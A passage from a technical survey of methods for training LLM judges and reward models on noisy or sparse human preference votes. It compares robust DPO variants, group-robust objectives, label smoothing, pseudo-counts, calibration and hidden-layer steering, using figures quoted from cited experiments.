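In an earlier test, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped the preferences in 40% of 10,000 pairs and trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the correct preferences and the final score, out of 1. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean votes. They also trained separate reward models and used each to train a language model. Softening the labels helped this time, with scores of 0.78 for the ordinary loss, 0.87 for softened labels and 0.94 for the corrected loss.

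This test suited the correction unusually well because the flips were random, their rate was known, and Chowdhury and colleagues had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which left little real ambiguity. The flip rate in the Anthropic conversations is unknown, so they tried four values and got the best results with 0.1. The corrected loss then improved the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

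More recent work also reduces the influence of suspicious pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped training labels for reward models on three datasets. One of its comparison methods was a variant of DivideMix, which treats examples with unusually high loss as probably mislabeled. The variant reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.067 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.109 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.067 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

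*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins look fragile during training. In its tests, these pairs more often had flipped labels. It reports better accuracy than methods designed for label noise, both with random flips and with flips that favored shorter answers. Biased flips are harder to detect from the loss alone because the biased votes have a low loss once a model has learned to favor shorter answers. A rule that relies on low-loss pairs would then reinforce the bias.

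### When pessimism helps

Suppose a model predicts A with probability 0.9 on many similar pairs, and 10% of the votes are for B. Xu and colleagues' weights with $\tau = 1$ count a vote for B nine times as much as a vote for A, so the B votes get half of the total weight. Wu and colleagues' weights with $\beta' = 1$ give the B votes 1.2% of the total.

If the B votes are mistakes, the worst-case weighting gives errors half of the total weight, and the best-case weighting correctly ignores them. If the B votes come from a minority that will be more common among future users, the worst-case weighting prepares the model for those users, and the best-case weighting ignores their preferences. The loss is the same in both cases, and a single vote per pair can't show which explanation is correct, so the choice between the two methods depends on an assumption about the data.

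Xu and colleagues tested the situation that favors pessimism. They trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that put most weight on fear in a text, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted toward anger. DPO got much worse as the shift increased, while both robust versions stayed stable.

In a larger experiment, a reward model scored ten answers to each prompt, and Xu and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Such pairs should contain few labeling errors as judged by that reward model. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, KL weights with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.75 and on a mathematics test from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the score on a multistep reasoning test from 0.44 to 0.36. The main experiments did not include randomly flipped labels. With $\tau = 0.01$, a pair whose loss is higher by 0.1 gets about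 22,000 times the weight, so a few mislabeled pairs could dominate a batch.

Ignoring high-loss pairs can discard correct votes, because difficult comparisons have a high loss even when the vote is correct. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, random labels did more damage on difficult chat and reasoning comparisons than on safety ones, so dropping high-loss pairs could remove some of the most important training evidence for those difficult comparisons.

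### Annotator groups

Knowing who cast a vote helps to separate minority opinions from errors. A group-based objective treats each group's preferences as one possible target and minimizes the loss for the worst-served group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on votes from group $g$. A random mistake has little influence on the weights because each group's loss is an average over many votes.

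A set built from annotator groups protects against a smaller group's disagreement, which a ball around the pooled votes usually misses. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer A only two times out of ten. The pooled share is 0.76. With the radius of 0.25 that Chen and colleagues used, the ball runs from 0.58 to 0.94, which excludes the smaller group's view. A radius of 0.79 would include it, but on a comparison where both groups agree at 0.9, that radius would allow anything from 0.34 to 1. The set built from groups would contain only 0.9 on that comparison, because it is wide only where the groups differ.

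A judge that gives one answer for everyone still has to compromise between the groups. In this example, predicting the pooled share of 0.76 gives a KL divergence of 0.06 from the larger group and 0.70 from the smaller one. Predicting 0.56 minimizes the worst-group divergence, which is then 0.28 for both groups. This is fairer to the smaller group, but it's a worse estimate of how the whole population would vote. Minimizing the worst-group cross-entropy would give 0.50, because that loss also counts the disagreement within each group.

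*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) avoids a similar problem by comparing each group's welfare with the best that a fixed policy could achieve for that group. The paper contrasts this approach with that of Latham and Moharrami (2026), which guarantees protected groups a minimum level of welfare. It also describes a method by Halpern and colleagues (2025) that learns a collection of reward functions whose disagreements match the split among annotators. This method is closer to what a vote-predicting judge needs, and it requires no group labels.

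The compromise is unnecessary if the prompt identifies the group whose preferences the judge is predicting. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can predict 0.9 for one group and 0.2 for the other. A developer could then combine the predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. The worst-group objective still determines which group's errors training corrects first. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the sampled group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

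### Group data and results

Ramesh and colleagues' method needs a group label for every vote. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups instead, but needs a record of which votes came from the same person. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on its assigned annotators' votes, and repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains a language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

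Inferring groups takes many votes per person when the groups are similar. Suppose one group prefers A in 60% of comparisons and an equally large group prefers it in 40%. Guessing a person's group from a single vote is correct 60% of the time, and guessing from 25 votes is correct 85% of the time. With one vote each, the procedure could sort people by chance differences in their votes and produce two reward models that appear to disagree more than any real groups do.

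Chakraborty and colleagues simulated users by giving GPT-4 different preferences. As one group came to dominate the training data, an ordinary reward model became less accurate for the other:

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

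Most of the loss had occurred by a ratio of 2:1, where accuracy for the minority was already below chance. The clustering procedure correctly assigned all 60 training users, who were split equally between two groups, after four rounds. The language model trained for the worst-served group beat its starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. Training with a single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0% when that model was trained on equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% when it was trained at 10:1. If each figure is based on the 50 test prompts alone, its standard error is about 7 points, so the advantage over a single reward model trained on equal groups is uncertain.

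Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. Across five runs with the language model Gemma-2B, their method lowered the loss for the worst-served country and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The survey gives the share of people in each country who chose each answer, but each training pair only contrasted the most popular answer with another chosen at random. The results therefore show better rankings for the worst-served countries, but don't test whether the model predicts what share of people there chose each answer.

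Ramesh and colleagues also compared their method with giving small groups more weight. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, this did nearly as well. It couldn't help when the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn. They add that their own method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can reduce average performance.

Different reward models tend to match the opinions of the same demographic groups poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions implied by reward scores with each group's survey answers. The overall match varied between models, but the groups ranked in a similar order in all of them. Training another reward model the usual way is therefore unlikely to improve the match for the lowest-ranked group.

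Sampling error is again a problem when groups are small. If 20 groups have the same true loss and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will on average be about 0.09 too high. The objective would then concentrate on the group whose loss was most overestimated. Jian and Yang's method combines uncertainty about group sizes with separate sets for prompts and votes, and its theoretical guarantee depends on the number of examples in the smallest group. Dividing annotators into more groups protects more kinds of minority but leaves fewer votes for each.

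## Other ways to learn from few annotations

A developer worried about sampling noise can soften the training targets, spread the same number of votes over more items, or train so few parameters that the judge can't memorize individual votes. None of these methods requires an adversary, and researchers have compared only some of them with adversarial training on the same data.

### Label smoothing

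Label smoothing needs just one label per item. With $y$ for the label, $K$ for the number of categories and a chosen share $\alpha$, the target is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With three categories and $\alpha = 0.3$, the labeled category gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, whether people agreed completely or were almost evenly split.

Kohli tested this on ChaosNLI as a free alternative to collecting many votes, averaging over five random starts of the model. Each label was the majority of 100 votes, so the labels were more reliable than those a developer could get from five votes.

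| Training target | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The best smoothing value closed a little over half of the gap in divergence, but soft labels made from only three votes did better (a divergence of 0.154 in the vote-count experiment). No amount of smoothing made the model better at recognizing which items divide people, as expected, since every smoothed target has the same entropy.

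Heavy smoothing treats every item as ambiguous, so it works well on ambiguous items and poorly on clear ones. Kohli divided the test items into thirds by the entropy of their human votes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the divergence on the most ambiguous third was 0.143, better than the 0.167 from 100-vote targets. On the clearest third it was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 from 100-vote targets.

Temperature scaling is a similar correction that developers apply after training. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, and a value above 1 makes every prediction less certain. Kohli found that it reduced the divergence of the model trained on 100-vote shares from 0.135 to 0.127, with $T$ around 1.2. That reduction of 0.008 is more than half of the 0.014 reduction from using 100 votes per item instead of five, although Kohli describes the results as essentially unchanged. Even a model trained on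 nearly noiseless targets was evidently overconfident on new items, which makes it more plausible that the adversary helps mainly by lowering confidence.

### Pseudo-counts

Pseudo-counts use the actual votes but add a small number $a$ to each category's count:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{n_k + a}{N + Ka}.$$

If five people vote 3–1–1 and $a = 1/3$, the target changes from $(0.60, 0.20, 0.20)$ to $(0.56, 0.22, 0.22)$. If the vote is unanimous, the target becomes $(0.89, 0.06, 0.06)$, so categories that nobody chose get some probability. The published adversary can't give probability to those categories.

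The formula mixes the vote shares with an even split, which gets a weight of $Ka/(N + Ka)$. In this example, the weight is one-sixth for five votes and about 1% for a hundred. The correction therefore shrinks as more votes make the shares more reliable, whereas Chen and colleagues' radius stays the same.

Pseudo-counts have a Bayesian justification. The prior for each item's $p^*$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares, with parameter $a$ for every category. Under this prior, the formula gives the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible values of $p^*$ weighted by their probability given the votes. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the posterior mean is the prediction with the lowest expected KL divergence from $p^*$. Pseudo-counts therefore minimize the average error over the plausible populations, while the adversarial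 objective minimizes the worst error.

The table extends the earlier calculation for two categories and five votes, in which a judge fits each item separately. It gives the average divergence from the population when $a = 1/2$.

| Population share of the leading category | Pseudo-counts | Exact KL adversary | Exact cross-entropy adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.027 |
| 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
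| 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Pseudo-counts are never the worst of the three, and they need no search. However, a judge that averages over similar items doesn't need this protection, and the softening biases it. If many items have $p^* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, the average five-vote target with $a = 1/3$ is $(0.72, 0.14, 0.14)$, which is 0.016 nats from $p^*$. The plain vote shares average to $p^*$ itself.

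Kohli's results with small samples fit this explanation fairly well. The table gives the KL divergence on ChaosNLI:

| Votes per item | Plain shares | $a = 1/3$ | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.145 |

With three or five votes, the lightest pseudo-counts made almost no difference and the heaviest clearly hurt. With ten votes, $a = 1/3$ lowered the divergence to 0.137, close to the 0.136 that the same model reached with 100 votes.

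Oddly, the largest gain came where the votes were least noisy. All these runs used a single random start of the model, from which ten plain votes did hardly better than five. The average for ten plain votes over five starts was 0.144, so the usual gain may be about half as large. Kohli adds that pseudo-counts also change training by giving every category a nonzero target, so better estimates of $p^*$ may not fully explain the gain.

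Smoothing the votes toward the average distribution of the training data, instead of toward an even split, would avoid much of the bias. Lyu and colleagues do this when they train on unordered labels. They choose the amount of smoothing with a leave-one-out test on validation items, which measures how well the remaining votes, once smoothed, predict the vote left out. This test requires at least two votes per item but no knowledge of $p^*$.

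Another kind of correction is meant to identify unreliable annotators. The best-known version, the Dawid–Skene model, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Kohli advises against using it for this purpose because it treats sincere disagreement as error.

### More items with one vote each

If a judge averages over similar items, a developer can also reduce noise by labeling more items instead of collecting more votes on the same ones. Suppose a judge can't distinguish the items in some large group. Their population shares for one answer vary with variance $\tau^2$, and a single vote on a given item has an average variance of $\sigma^2$. With $n$ items and $m$ votes on each, the variance of the overall vote share is

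$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm} = \frac{m\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{B},$$

where $B = nm$ is the total number of votes. For a fixed budget, this is lowest with one vote per item. If the shares average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.20$. Collecting ten votes per item would then take 2.5 times as many votes to reach the same precision.

A single vote is always 0 or 1, so it may seem impossible to learn a probability of 0.8 from single votes. A proper scoring rule makes it possible. One example is the Brier reward, $1 - (q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's probability that B is better and $y$ is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise. If a share $p^*$ of the population prefers B, the average reward is

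$$1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (q - p^*)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p^*$. With $p^* = 0.8$, a judge that reports 0.8 gets 0.84 on average, and one that reports 1 gets 0.80.

Majority labels remove this property even when the loss is proper. If 80% of people prefer B, then B wins 94% of five-person votes, and a judge trained on the winners learns to predict 0.94. A judge trained on just one of the five votes, chosen at random, would learn the correct 0.8.

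Memorization would undo this advantage, so single votes work best with many different items and few passes over them.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two training sets of 50,000 labels, one with ten labels for each of 5,000 response pairs and the other with one label for each of 50,000 pairs. The judge wrote out a number for the probability that response B was preferred. With ten labels per pair, it learned by supervised training to write the share of labels favoring B. With one label per pair, it learned by reinforcement learning with either a Brier or a logarithmic reward, and an answer without a readable number got the lowest reward.

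They tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs with ten labels each. The table shows the mean squared error between the predicted and actual shares.

| Method | Training labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, token probabilities | None | 0.1162 | 0.1775 |
| Temperature scaling | Separate calibration set | 0.0839 | 0.1173 |
| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 0.1033 |
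| Logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 0.1192 |
| Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |

The Brier reward with single labels gave the lowest error on both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of training pairs, but the training method changed along with the allocation. The choice of reward also mattered a great deal, since the logarithmic reward used the same 50,000 single labels but barely beat supervised training on Gemma and did worse on Qwen. The supervised method may also have been at a disadvantage because its loss is based on the exact text of the number. If the target is "0.8", the loss isn't designed to penalize "0.7" less than "0.1".

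A cleaner experiment would use the same loss for both training sets. This would be easy with a judge whose probabilities come from its logits, since cross-entropy on single votes is a proper score and needs no reinforcement learning. Kohli's vote-count experiment doesn't answer the question either, because it kept the set of items fixed.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, produced all the labels in this comparison instead of people, using a randomly chosen persona each time. The disagreement is therefore among personas of one model, and there are no careless or copied votes.

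Li and colleagues ran one test on human labels, using 1,000 comparisons judged by three experts. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 72.5% for supervised training with written reasoning and 68.6% without. For Qwen, the figures were 73.0%, 71.9% and 70.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so training on single labels had no clear advantage over the better supervised judge. The test measured only whether the judge picked the right winner, not whether its probabilities were accurate.

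### Calibrating the output

Temperature scaling did better than supervised training on Gemma even though it fits only one number. It is the simplest kind of output calibration, which leaves the judge unchanged.

A single temperature can't do very much. With $T = 2$, a prediction of $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ becomes $(0.52, 0.28, 0.20)$, but the order of the categories never changes. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. (It is named after the same distribution as the prior for pseudo-counts, but it is a separate method.) It computes

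$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(W \ln q + b).$$

The numbers in $b$ make each category more or less likely on every item, and the matrix $W$ lets the judge's probability for one category affect the prediction for another. For a five-point scale, $W$ and $b$ together contain only 30 numbers. Lyu and colleagues fitted them to individual human ratings, with a penalty to keep the correction simple.

They tested several calibrators on the same 14 benchmarks they had used for their version of adversarial fine-tuning. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B.

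| Method | Mean Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| One small neural network | 0.416 |
| Linear mapping from the printed label | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |

Part of the improvement comes from learning how often people use each rating. On SummEval's consistency criterion, where most expert ratings are fives, temperature scaling reduced the distance from 0.772 to 0.622, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.209.

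The linear mapping comes from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), which found that LLMs grading translations mostly used the highest labels, unlike human graders. The mapping needs only the judge's printed label, so it works with any commercial interface. In Lyu and colleagues' version, each label stands for the average human distribution on training items that received it, so a judge with a five-point scale can make only five different predictions. This version still came surprisingly close to Dirichlet calibration, which uses all of the judge's probabilities. The untrained judge's probabilities apparently contained little useful information beyond the label.

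Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution*, allow for the possibility that a judge makes different kinds of mistakes when it is confident than when it is uncertain. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, the method divides items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's prediction and trains a small neural network for each group. In their test, the three networks had a mean distance of 0.449, worse than the single network for all items. Using log probabilities as input lowered the distance to 0.396, perhaps because logarithms preserve the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999.

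These figures may understate how well the method works. Steindl and colleagues asked the judge to state the vote shares in words, whereas Lyu and colleagues used token probabilities. Steindl and colleagues also had no code to work from and had to choose the optimizer settings themselves.

Calibrators need little data. With 100 training items and some additional validation items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks where Lyu and colleagues tried this. The calibrator has 30 parameters, so it can't memorize the votes on individual items. But its only input is the judge's output, so if the judge gives two items the same probabilities, the calibrator does too, even if one item is controversial and the other isn't.

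The judge's uncertainty can still help a developer decide where to collect more votes. A 50–50 prediction may mean that people are divided or that the judge can't reliably predict their votes, and more votes are most useful in the second case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty with a small regression, fitted to existing labels, that estimates how far to trust the judge on each item. The entropy of the predicted distribution is the sum of the two kinds, so ranking items by entropy doesn't distinguish them. On ChaosNLI, ranking items by the second kind alone made better use of a labeling budget, but it was no better than a rule based on counts.

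### Correcting a hidden layer

Lyu and colleagues' own method, Human-Residual Steering, also keeps the judge's weights fixed, but it corrects the judge's internal calculations instead of its output. At one layer, it takes the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that the layer passes on, and adds a correction:

$$h' = h + s\,V a(x).$$

The columns of $V$ are a few directions, usually eight, in which the hidden state can move. The vector $a(x)$ gives the distance to move in each direction for the item $x$, and $s$ is an overall scale chosen on validation items. A linear formula computes $a(x)$ from the hidden state and the judge's original logits. The remaining layers then process $h'$ as usual and produce the new probabilities. Because the correction depends on the hidden state, it can differ between two items even when the judge's original output is the same.

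Training adjusts $V$ and the linear formula to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(q, y_j) + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over items. Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the individual votes and $S$ is a proper score, and the second term discourages large corrections. For unordered categories, the score is cross-entropy against the smoothed vote shares described earlier. For ratings, it is the ranked probability score:

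$$S(q, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big(F_q(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\big)^2,$$

where $F_q(k)$ is the predicted probability of a rating of $k$ or lower.

This score, where lower is better, accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If someone gives a 4 on a five-point scale, a prediction that puts all its probability on 5 gets a score of 1, and one that puts it all on 1 gets a score of 3. Cross-entropy would be infinite in both cases. With only three ratings per item, it seems useful to penalize a prediction of 5 less than a prediction of 1 when someone votes 4.

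Across the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, training with the ranked probability score instead of cross-entropy reduced the mean Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.389 to 0.370, but improved the ranked probability score itself by only 0.002. The second result is probably more reliable, because the Jensen–Shannon distance isn't a proper score.

Lyu and colleagues first tested whether a single layer offers enough control by computing corrections from the test items' own human ratings. These corrections reduced the mean distance from 0.565 to 0.179. The test is weak because the correction can change thousands of numbers to match three to six probabilities. Predicting the right correction for an item without its ratings is harder.

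With predicted corrections, the distance was 0.352, between those of Dirichlet calibration and adversarial fine-tuning. The rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.579, higher than the untrained judge's but lower than adversarial fine-tuning's. In a single run scored by KL divergence, however, steering did worse than Dirichlet calibration on eight of the 14 benchmarks. It did better on 12 of the 14 when scored by the ranked probability score or, for unordered labels, the Brier score. Steering's advantage over Dirichlet calibration, a much simpler formula, is therefore less certain than the mean distance suggests.

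Steering trains at most 115,000 parameters, while adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA trains 10.1 million, about 88 times as many. Training fewer parameters doesn't always save time. On ChaosNLI, steering took 238 minutes to train, more than twice as long as adversarial fine-tuning. A steered judge also has to run its upper layers twice for every item it grades.

Having fewer parameters should leave less room to memorize votes, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this directly by varying the number of votes per item. The learned corrections also transfer poorly to other benchmarks, with a mean error of 0.850, compared with 0.732 for Dirichlet calibration.

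Steering can still make estimates from a small number of new human ratings more precise. Lyu and colleagues combined the judge's predictions with human ratings for 10% of the test items to estimate statistics for the whole set. On HelpSteer2 and the coding part of HelpSteer3, the estimates were as precise as if the researchers had collected 38% to 39% more human ratings. The untrained judge helped little or made the estimates worse.

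### Requirements and direct comparisons

The methods differ in what a developer needs to have. The item counts below are the training set sizes from the experiments, and smaller or larger sets may also work.

| Method | Votes per item | Training items | Access to the judge | Settings to choose | Tested against adversarial fine-tuning on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | One label | 2,179 | Weights | $\alpha$ | No |
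| Pseudo-counts | 3 to 10 | 2,179 | Weights | $a$ | No |
| Single votes with the Brier reward | 1 | 50,000 | Weights | Reinforcement learning settings | No |
| Output calibration | About 3 or more | 100 to 17,986 | Probabilities, or only the printed label | Few or none | Yes |
| Human-Residual Steering | About 3 or more | 100 to 17,986 | Weights and hidden states | Layer, number of directions, scale | Yes |
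| Adversarial fine-tuning | More than 1 for the adversary to act | 100 to 17,986 | Weights | $\alpha$, radius, inner steps | – |

Only output calibration and Human-Residual Steering have been compared with the adversarial method on the same judge, data splits and human ratings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the adversary, because adversarial fine-tuning also trains far more parameters. Nobody appears to have compared label smoothing or pseudo-counts with the adversarial method on an LLM judge.
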